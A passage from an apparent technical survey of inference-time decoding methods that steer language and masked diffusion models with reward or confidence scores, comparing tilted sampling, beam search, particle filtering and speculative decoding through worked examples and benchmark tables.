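|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.431 | 62.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.535 | 81.9% | 52.1% |
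| Limit of large β | 0.368 | 0.632 | 100% | 57.9% |

Even in the limit, the decoder takes A 36.8% of the time, because 14 of the 38 successful answers go through A and the tilt keeps the successful answers in their original proportions.

The last column shows the success rate when the decoder tilts only the choice between A and B and the base model finishes unaided. At β = 1, tilting the later steps as well raises the success rate from 20% to 40% after A and from 80% to 92% after B. A decoder that can steer only this one step does better by always taking B, which succeeds 80% of the time. The tilted probabilities for one step are therefore right only if the decoder tilts the later steps in the same way.

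The example also shows that the choice of β depends on how much one values correctness relative to staying close to the base model. At β = 1, the base model scores 0.38 on the penalised objective and the tilted distribution scores 0.50. A decoder that produces only right answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of 0.97 from the base model, so it scores 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. Someone who cares only about correctness should therefore choose a much larger β.

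Exponentiating the chance of success, as exp(βs), approximates the average of the exponentials well only when β is small. At β = 1 it gives A a probability of 0.56, which is close to the correct value. At β = 10 it gives A a probability of 0.006 instead of the correct 0.368, so the sampler almost always takes the step with the higher score.

### What a perfect score would save

Without scores for unfinished answers, a decoder can still sample from the tilted distribution by generating complete answers and discarding most of the bad ones, but this quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 yes-or-no choices, only one combination is right, and the base model guesses each choice with even odds. The decoder has to generate about a million (2²⁰) complete answers, on average, to find the right one.

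A perfect PRM would assign the first wrong choice a zero chance of success. The decoder could then reject it immediately and draw again, which would take two draws per choice on average, or 40 for the whole puzzle. The decoder would need to keep only one partial answer at a time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this. The compute needed to sample complete answers grows with the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any complete answer, which is about a million for the puzzle. With exact values, the compute depends on the largest such factor for a single step, which is 2, multiplied by the number of steps. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method that can only sample answers and look up their rewards needs compute that grows with the factor for complete answers.

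The decoder can also avoid scoring every word in the vocabulary by drawing a step from the base model and keeping it with a probability proportional to its value. For the choice between A and B in the limit of large β, it would keep every B and one in four A's. This takes about two draws on average and gives A 36.8% of the time.

However, exact values are usually impractical to compute. The value of the puzzle's empty answer would give the share of all possible answers that are right, which can be as hard to find as a solution. For masked diffusion models, Bilal and colleagues note that computing h exactly takes as much computation as running the whole generation process from every candidate. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) describes the same problem in continuous diffusion models, where practitioners usually estimate h from a limited number of samples. In practice, a PRM trained on rollouts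 therefore replaces the exact value, so the proof of exactness no longer applies.

### The same rule in masked diffusion models

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *D-DOIT* that the step rule also holds for masked diffusion models, where z is a partly masked sequence and z′ is the sequence after the next round of filling in. The base distribution is the one that the network and its decoder produce together. If the network is imperfect, changing the order in which the decoder fills the masked positions can change the base distribution, and therefore the target.

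When the decoder fills several blanks in one round, it has to score the resulting sequence as a whole. In the sentence with "Paris, France" or "Rome, Italy", filling both blanks at once gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. Suppose the matching pairs earn a reward of 1. Reweighting each blank separately changes nothing, because every word has a 50% chance of ending up in a matching pair, so the decoder has to reweight whole pairs to remove the mismatches.

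D-DOIT therefore draws several candidates for the whole next sequence and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to their estimated h. To estimate h, it has the network fill all the remaining blanks at once and scores the result with the reward function. This avoids long rollouts but biases the estimate. In the city sentence, for example, filling both blanks at once earns the reward only half the time, so the estimate is too low for a decoder that will fill them one by one. Wu and colleagues state that the exact rule's guarantee doesn't carry over to the practical sampler.

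In a protein design test, 68.1% of D-DOIT's sequences met the criteria for both stability and structure, the highest rate among the methods compared. On one of the two DNA design tasks, however, a search that only compared finished sequences achieved much of the same gain in the same running time. Even so, D-DOIT needs only reward values for complete sequences, so it can work with a laboratory simulator or any other scoring program.

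### Sampling or maximising

A decoder that maximises reward drops the KL penalty. If a single answer has the highest reward, the optimal distribution then gives it all the probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to write more than one story. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the objective does not favour a mixture of them over repeating one.

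This argument is weaker for tasks with one correct result. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this for translation and summarisation, where a user may want only the best output, but they reply that a full distribution also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty. Even so, most users would be happy if the model answered £100 to the coat problem every time.

A stronger reason, which also applies to such problems, is that PRMs make mistakes. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, argue that search methods treat the scores as exact and so find answers that score well without being right. They use particle filtering, which keeps many partial answers at once, and say that sampling relies on the reward model "only up-to a certain probability". They argue that errors in the scores affect the single highest-scoring answer (the mode) more than the broad range of answers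 that a sampler usually produces (the typical set).

The coat problem illustrates the size of this effect. Its most likely opening, "Add", leads to the right answer only 5% of the time. Suppose that a PRM wrongly scores "Add" at 0.95 and scores the other two openings correctly. A decoder that takes the highest-scoring opening and leaves the rest to the base model succeeds 5% of the time. A decoder that samples the opening in proportion to base probability times score picks "Add" 62% of the time and succeeds 36% of the time, nearly as often as the unguided model's 38%. With correct scores, sampling succeeds 81% of the time and taking the highest-scoring opening succeeds 90% of the time. On this problem, sampling's success rate is therefore nine points lower than the alternative's when the PRM is right and 31 points higher when it is badly wrong.

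When rewards have no upper limit, a low base probability protects against reward model errors only if β is moderate. Suppose a reward model gives a nonsensical answer a score of 5, all other answers score 0, and the base model would produce the nonsense once in a million attempts. At β = 1, the nonsensical answer's weight rises 148-fold, but it remains very rare. At β = 3, its weight rises more than three-million-fold, and it makes up 77% of the samples.

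Evidence from training also suggests caution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties let developers gain more reward from an imperfect reward model at the same distance from the base model, but no more of the reward they wanted. Staying close to the base model limits the effect of errors in the reward model but doesn't correct them.

Maximisers can also do worse at maximising reward, even with perfect values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example, shown here for an answer of 20 yes-or-no choices. If the first choice is "yes", the reward is about 0.002 whatever comes next. If it is "no", the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are all "no", and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses at random, so the expected reward is about 0.002 after "yes" and 0.001 after "no". A decoder that always takes the step with the higher value chooses "yes" first and gets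 0.002. Even a search that keeps the 512 best partial answers at every step drops all those beginning with "no" by the halfway point.

A sampler that weights answers by their reward chooses "no" a third of the time. It then uses exact values to reach the full reward, so its average is about 0.33. The maximiser fails because the values are calculated as if the base model will finish unaided, but the decoder continues to steer it. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that maximising earns more than sampling in other cases. In the choice between A and B, both reach 100% if the values are exact and the tilt is strong enough.

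### Energy-based decoding

Tilted sampling can use a reward model that scores only complete answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, energy-based decoding, in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*. They designed it for models without instruction training, which often continue a question as if it were part of a document instead of answering it. The "energy" of an answer x is −ln p(x) − βR(x), so answers with low energy are both likely under the base model and highly rewarded.

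The decoder first generates four answers and scores them. It rescales the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and starts from the best answer. It then makes twelve attempts to improve it. In each attempt, it cuts the current answer at a random block boundary, keeps the text before the cut and has the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

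min(1, exp(β × (new score − old score)))

A better version always replaces the old one, but the decoder also sometimes accepts a worse version, which makes the procedure a sampler. At β = 3.5, the default, it accepts a version 0.2 standard deviations worse half the time and one a full standard deviation worse 3% of the time.

The acceptance rule contains no base-model probabilities because the base model generates the new endings. Likely endings already come up more often, so including their probability in the rule would count it twice. If the decoder ran indefinitely, its answers would follow the reward-tilted distribution. Twelve attempts starting from the best of four give only an approximation.

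Energy-based decoding raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, from 8.8 to 44.5. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 problems from 55.8% to 72.0%, compared with 66.4% for Karan and Du's sampling method, which uses no reward and favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability. Averaged over three tests of mathematics, science and programming, energy-based decoding with Qwen2.5-7B took about 94 seconds per question, compared with 343 for Karan and Du's method and 10 for ordinary generation.

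A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well on MATH-500 (72.0%) as one with 8 billion (72.2%). However, the main comparison omits the simplest alternative, generating sixteen answers and keeping the one that the same reward model scores highest. The results show that a reward helps these models a great deal, but they don't separate the benefit of reward-tilted sampling from that of picking the best answer.

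## Search and sampling algorithms that use step scores

A decoder can't score every possible next step, so it draws a few candidates from the base model, scores them with a PRM and continues from some of them. Search algorithms keep the highest-scoring candidates to maximise reward. Sampling algorithms choose among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, to approximate a reward-tilted distribution.

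### Keeping the highest scores

The simplest search, best-of-N, generates N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Step-level best-of-N applies the same rule throughout the answer:

1. Draw N candidates for the next step from the base model.
2. Have the PRM score the answer so far with each candidate added.
3. Append the highest-scoring candidate, discard the others and return to the first step until the answer is complete.

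If the PRM underrates a good step, the decoder loses it for good. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping k partial answers instead of one:

1. Draw several continuations of each of the k partial answers.
2. Score all of them.
3. Keep the k with the highest scores, even if they all continue the same partial answer.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete and return the one with the highest score.

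Step-level best-of-N and beam search both maximise reward, and both gain little from extra candidates. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested them with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a PRM of the same size. The model alone solved 73.8% of MATH-500 problems. Step-level best-of-N solved 75.8% with eight candidates and 76.0% with sixteen, while beam search solved 78.2% with a beam size of either four or eight.

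A larger search can lower accuracy, because it has more chances to find a step that the PRM scores too highly. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), the accuracy of beam search on data-analysis tasks fell from 33.6% to 30.9% when the search budget was increased, and recovered only to 32.4% with a still larger budget. The PRM had 72 billion parameters, but it was trained for mathematics. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that beam search and other tree searches did no better than best-of-N on complete answers, despite using more compute. The base model often produced a correct answer that the PRM failed to rank first. Best-of-N also did better than the chunk-by-chunk search in chatbot tests by Xie and colleagues, which used their SP-PRM reward model. GPT-4 judged 78% of the replies that best-of-N chose from 64 candidates to be at least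 as good as the unguided model's, compared with 74% for the chunk-by-chunk search.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) keeps the search but changes what it maximises. Its maximin search favours steps that still look good under the worst plausible errors in the scores, so a single very high score counts for less. This improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average without further training.

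### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, as best-of-N does, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the candidate's score. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, so the output follows the base model's own distribution. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A candidate with a score of 0.9 is 1.2 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.7 at β = 1, and 55 times as likely at β = 20.

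On complete answers, the output approaches the reward-tilted distribution as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the target and the output is at most

sinh²(β/2) / n

At β = 1 this is 0.27/n, so four candidates bring it below 0.07. The guarantee weakens quickly as the tilt gets stronger. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) uses β = 20 to choose steps, and guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 would then take over a billion candidates. The bound covers the worst case, in which the best candidates are very rare, so the real divergence may be much smaller.

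To follow the tilted distribution when it chooses single steps, the decoder has to weight each candidate by h, the expected exponentiated reward, instead of exp(βr). In the earlier choice between step A (probability 0.7, 20% success) and step B (probability 0.3, 80% success), h is proportional to the chance of success when β is very large, and the correct share of A is 0.37. The two rules then choose A this often:

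| Candidates drawn | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.37 |

With few candidates, soft best-of-n stays too close to the base model, because four draws often contain no B. Best-of-N overshoots the target and moves further past it as N grows.

### Accepting or rejecting one step at a time

Step-level rejection sampling needs only one partial answer and one candidate at a time. Let V be the PRM's estimate of the chance of success, and let η be the largest factor by which a single step can raise V.

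1. Draw one candidate step from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability V(after the step) / (η × V(before the step)).
3. If the decoder rejects the step, draw another from the same point.

In the choice between A and B, V is 0.38 before the step and at most 0.8 after it, so η is 2.1. With exact values, this sampler follows the target exactly.

The decoder needs η draws on average for each step it keeps. Nobody knows η in advance for a real PRM, so the developer has to guess. An η of 10 would waste most of the draws in this example. If η is too low, the formula gives the best steps an acceptance probability above 1. The decoder has to cap that probability at 1, so it takes those steps too rarely.

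### One round of particle filtering

Particle filtering, or sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), develops N partial answers, called particles, side by side. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes three operations that repeat until the answers are complete:

1. **Extend.** The base model adds a step to every particle.
2. **Reweight.** The decoder updates each particle's weight, here using the PRM's score.
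3. **Resample.** The decoder draws N particles at random from the current N, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed. It then makes all the weights equal again.

Suppose four particles each contain a first step for the coat problem, and the PRM gives the fourth a low score even though its step is sound. The scores add up to 2.0, so each particle's share of the total is half its score.

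| Particle | First step | Score | Share | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divide £80 by 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 9% |
| B | Let x be the original price | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 24% |
| C | Add 20% of £80 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% |
| D | £80 is four fifths of the price | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 66% |

To resample, the decoder can draw four random numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.45 selects A, one from 0.45 to 0.75 selects B, one from 0.75 to 0.90 selects C, and a higher one selects D. If the numbers are 0.12, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.93, the survivors are A, A, B and D. The two copies of A can continue in different ways. D survived by chance and C did not, although C scored higher. A beam search that keeps two partial answers would always drop D.

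Resampling at every step reduces variety, so many versions resample only when the weights become uneven. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) measures unevenness with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 3.1 out of a possible 4. With a threshold of 2, the decoder would skip resampling and carry the weights into the next round.

The formula that converts scores to weights determines how strongly resampling favors high-scoring particles. Puri and colleagues exponentiate the weights before resampling, which would give the four particles shares of 0.36, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18. Another common choice is the odds, score/(1 − score), which gives particle A a share of 0.81 and the others 0.13, 0.04 and 0.02.

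### When the PRM scores the whole answer so far

If the PRM's score covers only the newest step, that score is the particle's weight after resampling. If it covers the whole answer so far, the decoder has to divide the new score by the old one, because the previous resampling has already taken the old score into account. The second round might look like this:

| Particle | Old score | New score | Weight (new/old) | Share |
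|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| A, second copy | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

D gets the largest share, although its score isn't the highest, because its score tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. In the first round, a particle with a score of 0.2 received 0.4 copies on average. Multiplying that by 3 gives 1.2, which is what B received in that round with a score of 0.6. Dividing by the previous score thus corrects for the earlier mistake. If the decoder multiplied the two scores instead, the first copy of A would have a weight of 0.81 and D a weight of 0.12, almost a sevenfold difference, even though their current scores are 0.9 and 0.6.

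Golowich and colleagues use the ratio of each score to the one before it. When these ratios are multiplied over a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel and leave the outcome reward divided by the first score, so the target is the base model's distribution weighted by the outcome reward. Puri and colleagues multiply the step scores themselves by default, which suits a PRM that judges whether each step is correct. When they compared several scoring rules on 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose fastest with the number of particles when the PRM read the partial answer as one block and gave it a single score.

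Particle filtering converges to its target distribution only as the number of particles grows. If the decoder has four particles and all of them have gone wrong, it still has to copy some of them. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect PRM, the number of particles may have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, whereas rejection sampling needs only one. They therefore combine the two methods. The decoder repeatedly picks a surviving particle at random, extends it by one step and applies the acceptance rule, until it has accepted N new particles.

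### Particle filtering compared with search

Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with beam search and best-of-N on MATH-500 and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Each method could generate 32 answers per problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied the scores. Particle filtering sampled during generation, then returned the finished particle that a reward model scored highest. The table gives the percentage solved on MATH-500, with the number solved on AIME in brackets.

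| Base model | Single greedy answer | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.4 (1) | 67.8 (1) | 76.2 (5) | 79.3 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0 (3) | 81.8 (4) | 83.0 (4) | 84.6 (7) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6 (5) | 82.6 (5) | 86.9 (7) | 87.7 (10) |

Particle filtering scored highest in every row, but on MATH-500 its lead over beam search shrank from 3.1 points with the weakest base model to 0.8 points, or four problems, with the strongest. It also needed fewer samples than a variant of beam search that runs several separate searches in parallel. With Llama-3.1-8B, eight particles did as well as 128 answers from that variant.

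The same mathematical PRM also helped on other subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B and 32 particles, particle filtering answered 84.2% of 325 chemistry questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N and 80.5% for beam search. On 150 questions about financial documents, particle filtering with eight particles answered 70.3% correctly, while the best of the other methods, majority vote, answered 68.7%.

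Baselines vary considerably between papers. Puri and colleagues report 84.0% on MATH-500 for a majority vote among 32 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding* reports 88.0% for a vote among 64 answers from the same model, slightly more than particle filtering with 32 answers and a PRM. The number of answers and other settings differ, but a lead of a point or two over a single baseline is still weak evidence.

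Golowich and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N on each problem in MATH-500, because a benchmark average can hide problems on which a method lowers accuracy. They ran each method 100 times per problem, with N = 32, a small Qwen2.5 base model and the same 7-billion-parameter PRM. Both methods returned the candidate with the highest final score, so they differed only in the resampling along the way. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, and the pattern was similar on AIME 2024 and 2025.

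Higher accuracy may not come from sampling the target distribution more closely. When Golowich and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the PRM's scores on ten of the problems, accuracy often rose even as the estimated distance from the target distribution grew. They suspect that exaggerating the differences removes wrong partial answers more effectively but also loses some right ones. This can still help a user who needs only one right answer.

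### Using the PRM to decide when a small model is good enough

In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them, accepting or replacing tokens in such a way that the text follows the large model's distribution exactly. Reward-guided speculative decoding gives up this exactness and checks whole steps with a PRM:

1. The small model writes the next step.
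2. The PRM scores it.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the decoder keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes a new one, which the decoder keeps without scoring it.

The decoder's output is a mixture of the small model's high-scoring steps and the large model's unfiltered steps, so it neither maximises reward nor samples from a reward-tilted distribution. Suppose each model chooses between steps A and B, which the PRM scores at 0.2 and 0.8. The small model chooses B 30% of the time and the large model 80% of the time. The decoder keeps every B from the small model and passes the other 70% of cases to the large one, so it ends up with B 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% of the time. The mixture can therefore do better than the large model alone.

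*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding* includes a proof that, for a given limit on how often the large model steps in, a fixed threshold gives the highest expected score. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model with help from a 72-billion-parameter model solved 88.0% of the problems. The large model alone solved 85.6% and used more than four times as much computation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with help from a 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.6%, compared with 83.2% for the larger model alone, and the small model handled 48% of the problems without help.

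The method depends on a suitable PRM. On AlpacaEval, it had to use a reward model for complete answers instead. The combination won 18.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 7.1% for the small model and 24.5% for the large model.

Guided Speculative Inference, which Rowan and Khisti extend, also uses a small model but does aim at the large model's tilted distribution. The small model drafts N candidates for the next step, and the decoder picks one at random with weights of

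exp(βr) × p_large(step) / p_small(step)

The ratio of a step's probability under the large model to its probability under the small one corrects for drawing candidates from the small model. A step four times as likely under the small model as under the large one loses three quarters of its weight. At β = 20, lowering the step's score by about 0.07 would have the same effect, so the reward dominates the choice. The correction fails for any step that the small model would never write. Rowan and Khisti therefore draw candidates from several small models with different training, so that only one of them has to be able to produce the step. If the chosen candidate still does badly, the large model takes over.

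### What the algorithms cost

Let T be the number of steps in an answer and N the number of candidates or particles per round. For beam search, N includes every continuation the decoder scores in a round.

| Method | Steps generated | PRM calls | Scoring rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on complete answers | N × T | N | 1 |
| Step-level best-of-N, ordinary or soft | N × T | N × T | T |
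| Beam search | N × T | N × T | T |
| Particle filtering | N × T | N × T | T |
| Step-level rejection sampling | about η × T | about η × T | about η × T |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding | T by the small model, plus replacements by the large one | T | T |

In tests of reward-guided speculative decoding, answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 18 steps. For an 18-step answer, particle filtering with 32 particles calls the PRM 576 times in 18 batches, best-of-32 calls it 32 times in one batch, and reward-guided speculative decoding calls it 18 times.

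Puri and colleagues note that particle filtering takes about as long as generating N answers independently if the system stores its earlier computations. However, each round has to wait for its slowest particle, and they acknowledge that running a reward model often adds considerable delay. Methods that can also go back and delete steps are slower, since their running time grows with the square of the number of steps.

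Counting only generated answers leaves out the computation used to score them. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model uses 3 billion operations to generate a token, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM uses 14 billion to process it. In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, generating and scoring 32 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model would therefore take as much computation as generating about 180 unscored ones, enough for a much larger majority vote. Scoring adds less delay than these figures suggest, because a PRM processes all the tokens of a step at once, which takes about as long as generating a single token.

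### Newer base models

Most of these comparisons use Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues applied particle filtering without a PRM to newer models, including Qwen3-4B, in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026). They argue that PRMs are expensive, work only in the subjects they were trained for and become overconfident on long, unfamiliar answers.

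The particle weights come from the entropy H of the base model's own predictions. Each step multiplies a particle's weight by exp(−H), so an entropy of 0.2 gives a factor 2.7 times as large as an entropy of 1.2. In practice, the entropies are first rescaled within each group, because otherwise one particle can dominate the resampling. With up to 32 particles, this method raised pass@1 on hard mathematics problems by an average of 6.1 points over independent sampling. Resampling can therefore still help a stronger model, although here the weights used the base model's confidence in place of a reward.

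## The case for following the model's own confidence

Giannone and colleagues replaced a PRM's scores with the entropy of the base model's own predictions, which takes almost no compute to calculate. This method needs no labelled steps and no separate reward model, so errors in a reward model can't affect it. Kang, Zhao and Song point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the language model it scores, and that it can give high ratings to text that exploits its weaknesses.

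Confidence-based decoding can only strengthen preferences the base model already has. It can't make replies less harmful, for example, unless the model already gives harmless replies a higher probability. The case for it is therefore strongest in areas such as mathematics and puzzles, where a well-trained model's most confident predictions are usually right.

### Three measures of confidence

Decoders for masked diffusion models mostly use one of three scores to compare blanks. The first, top probability, is the probability of the most likely token in a blank. The second, margin, is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. The third is entropy, where a lower value means more confidence.

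The three scores can disagree. Suppose the network gives three digits probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in Sudoku cell A. In cell B, it gives one digit 0.40 and six others 0.10 each.

| Score | Cell A | Cell B | Filled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |
| Entropy | 0.86 | 1.75 | A |

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposed the margin rule because a cell's top probability can be high even when a second digit is almost as likely, as in cell A. If the probabilities were exact, A would still be the safer choice, since its most likely digit would be right 50% of the time, compared with 40% for B. Any advantage of the margin rule therefore depends on how a trained network's probabilities differ from the true ones, which only experiments can show.

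Top probability, margin and entropy all indicate high confidence when one token has nearly all the probability. Fang and colleagues derive a formula by which a margin of at least 0.9 guarantees a top probability above 0.9, and a low enough entropy gives a similar guarantee.

### Two decoders called "confidence-based"

Jeon and colleagues found that researchers use the name "confidence-based decoding" for two different procedures, and sometimes describe one while testing the other. In their simplest forms, both fill one blank per round. Low-confidence remasking (LCR) samples first and chooses afterwards:

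1. Sample a token for every blank.
2. Look up the probability that the model gave each sampled token.
3. Keep the token with the highest probability and mask the others again.

Top-probability position selection (TPP) chooses first and samples afterwards:

1. Find the probability of the likeliest token in every blank.
2. Choose the blank where this probability is highest.
3. Sample a token for that blank and keep it, even if it isn't the likeliest one.

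At temperature zero, sampling always returns the likeliest token, so both procedures fill the same blank with the same token. At higher temperatures they differ. Suppose one blank has two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, TPP chooses the first blank and fills it with the unlikely token 10% of the time. LCR never keeps that token in this round, because either token from the second blank has a higher probability. LCR therefore stays close to greedy decoding even at high temperatures, which reduces the variety of its answers.

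### Why near-certain tokens make a text more consistent

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and a completely predictable text has a perplexity of 1. Fang and colleagues consider a decoder that fills a blank only when its likeliest token has a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that the perplexity of the decoder's output is at most e^h, where

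h = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + δ ln(V − 1)

and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof relies on the fact that the average surprise of a token sampled from a distribution equals the distribution's entropy. The value h is the highest entropy possible when the top probability is at least 1 − δ, which occurs when all the other tokens share the remaining δ equally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit on perplexity is 14.4 for a threshold of 0.80, 2.1 for 0.95 and 1.2 for 0.99.

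The bound assumes that the model scores its own output, so it shows that the text is consistent with the model's predictions, not that it is correct. A wrong solution to the coat problem that ends in £96 could have a very low perplexity. The bound also requires the decoder to fill a blank only when a token is near-certain, whereas LCR and TPP fill one in every round, however uncertain the best option is. Fang and colleagues call the strategy myopic because each choice changes the predictions for the remaining blanks.

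Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit when they scored text with a separate model, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Text from a masked diffusion model had a much lower perplexity when the decoder used the margin rule instead of random order. The variety of tokens within each text stayed about the same, but the team had to add random noise to the margins to preserve it.

One explanation for the benefit of confidence-based decoding is how masked diffusion models learn. In training, a model has to predict missing tokens from every possible pattern of visible ones, and some of these tasks are much harder than others. A decoder that first fills in the tokens the model is most confident about can avoid many of the hard tasks.

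In one artificial test, each sequence contained random tokens and a larger number of dependent tokens, each showing whether three particular random tokens were all the same. Working out a dependent token from the random ones is easy, but inferring the random tokens from the dependent ones requires satisfying many constraints at once. With 100 random and 200 dependent tokens, decoding in random order got 62.8% of the dependent tokens right, worse than the 75% from naive guessing. The margin rule got 88.9% right with the same kind of network.

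### How many blanks to fill at once

Confidence can also tell a decoder how many blanks to fill before it runs the network again. Filling several at once can produce mismatches such as "Paris, Italy", but two blanks can mismatch in this way only if both are uncertain. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*, analyse a rule that limits the total uncertainty in each round:

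1. Run the network and go through the remaining blanks in random order.
2. Sample a token for each blank and add the blank's entropy to a running total.
3. Once the total exceeds a budget η, run the network again and start a new total.

In the city sentence, each blank has an entropy of 0.69. With a budget of 0.5, the decoder fills one blank and then runs the network again. If the first word was "Paris", the network now predicts "France" with certainty.

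Cai and Li prove that this rule samples accurately and often needs fewer rounds than there are tokens. Let L be the number of tokens, H the entropy of the true distribution over complete texts, and ε the acceptable KL divergence between that distribution and the decoder's output. With a budget of η = ε / (4(log₂ L + 1)), the decoder stays within ε on average and needs an expected number of rounds of at most

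4(H/ε + 1)(log₂ L + 1) + 1

Apart from the constants and the logarithm, the limit on the number of rounds is H/ε. For 1,024 tokens with H = 10 and ε = 1, the limit is 485 rounds, less than half the 1,024 needed to fill one blank at a time. For a text four times as long with the same entropy, the limit rises by at most 88 rounds. The guarantee is useful only when entropy is low. At H = 30, the limit for 1,024 tokens is 1,365 rounds, which is worse than filling the blanks one at a time. The user doesn't need to know H in advance, because the decoder fills more blanks per round when the predictions are more certain.

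The proof assumes that the network's predictions are exact and that the decoder goes through the blanks in random order within each round. Many practical decoders instead start with the blanks whose predictions are most certain. Cai and Li prove that with this order, the same budget rule can produce an error proportional to H, even for some distributions with low entropy. Their theorem therefore supports using confidence to decide how many blanks to fill, but not which ones to fill first. They also cite experiments in which a similar rule that took the most certain blanks first was much faster than random unmasking without loss of quality, so the worst case may be uncommon in practice.

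### Large gains on Sudoku, small ones on language

The best-known evidence for choosing blanks by confidence comes from logic puzzles. Kim and colleagues trained small masked diffusion models on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out, for example, who lives in which house. They then changed only the order in which the decoder filled the blanks. They also trained left-to-right models with 42 million parameters, while the diffusion models had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

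| Method | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, top probability | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, margin | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |
| Left-to-right model taught a solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |

On Sudoku, the margin rule raised accuracy from below 7% to about 90%. Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage over the top-probability rule to the many cells where several digits have similar probabilities. The margin rule also solved half of the harder puzzles, which required trial and error or a strategy absent from the training data. The left-to-right model solved only 9.7% of the ordinary puzzles when it was not taught the solving order.

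The gains on language tasks are much smaller. In *CORD*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the three scores on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They also tested a decoder that splits the answer into blocks and completes them from left to right. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of programming problems and Sudoku.

| Test | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | Left-to-right blocks |
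|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.7 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 76.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 18.0 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 28.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.8 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Sudoku | 17.1 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

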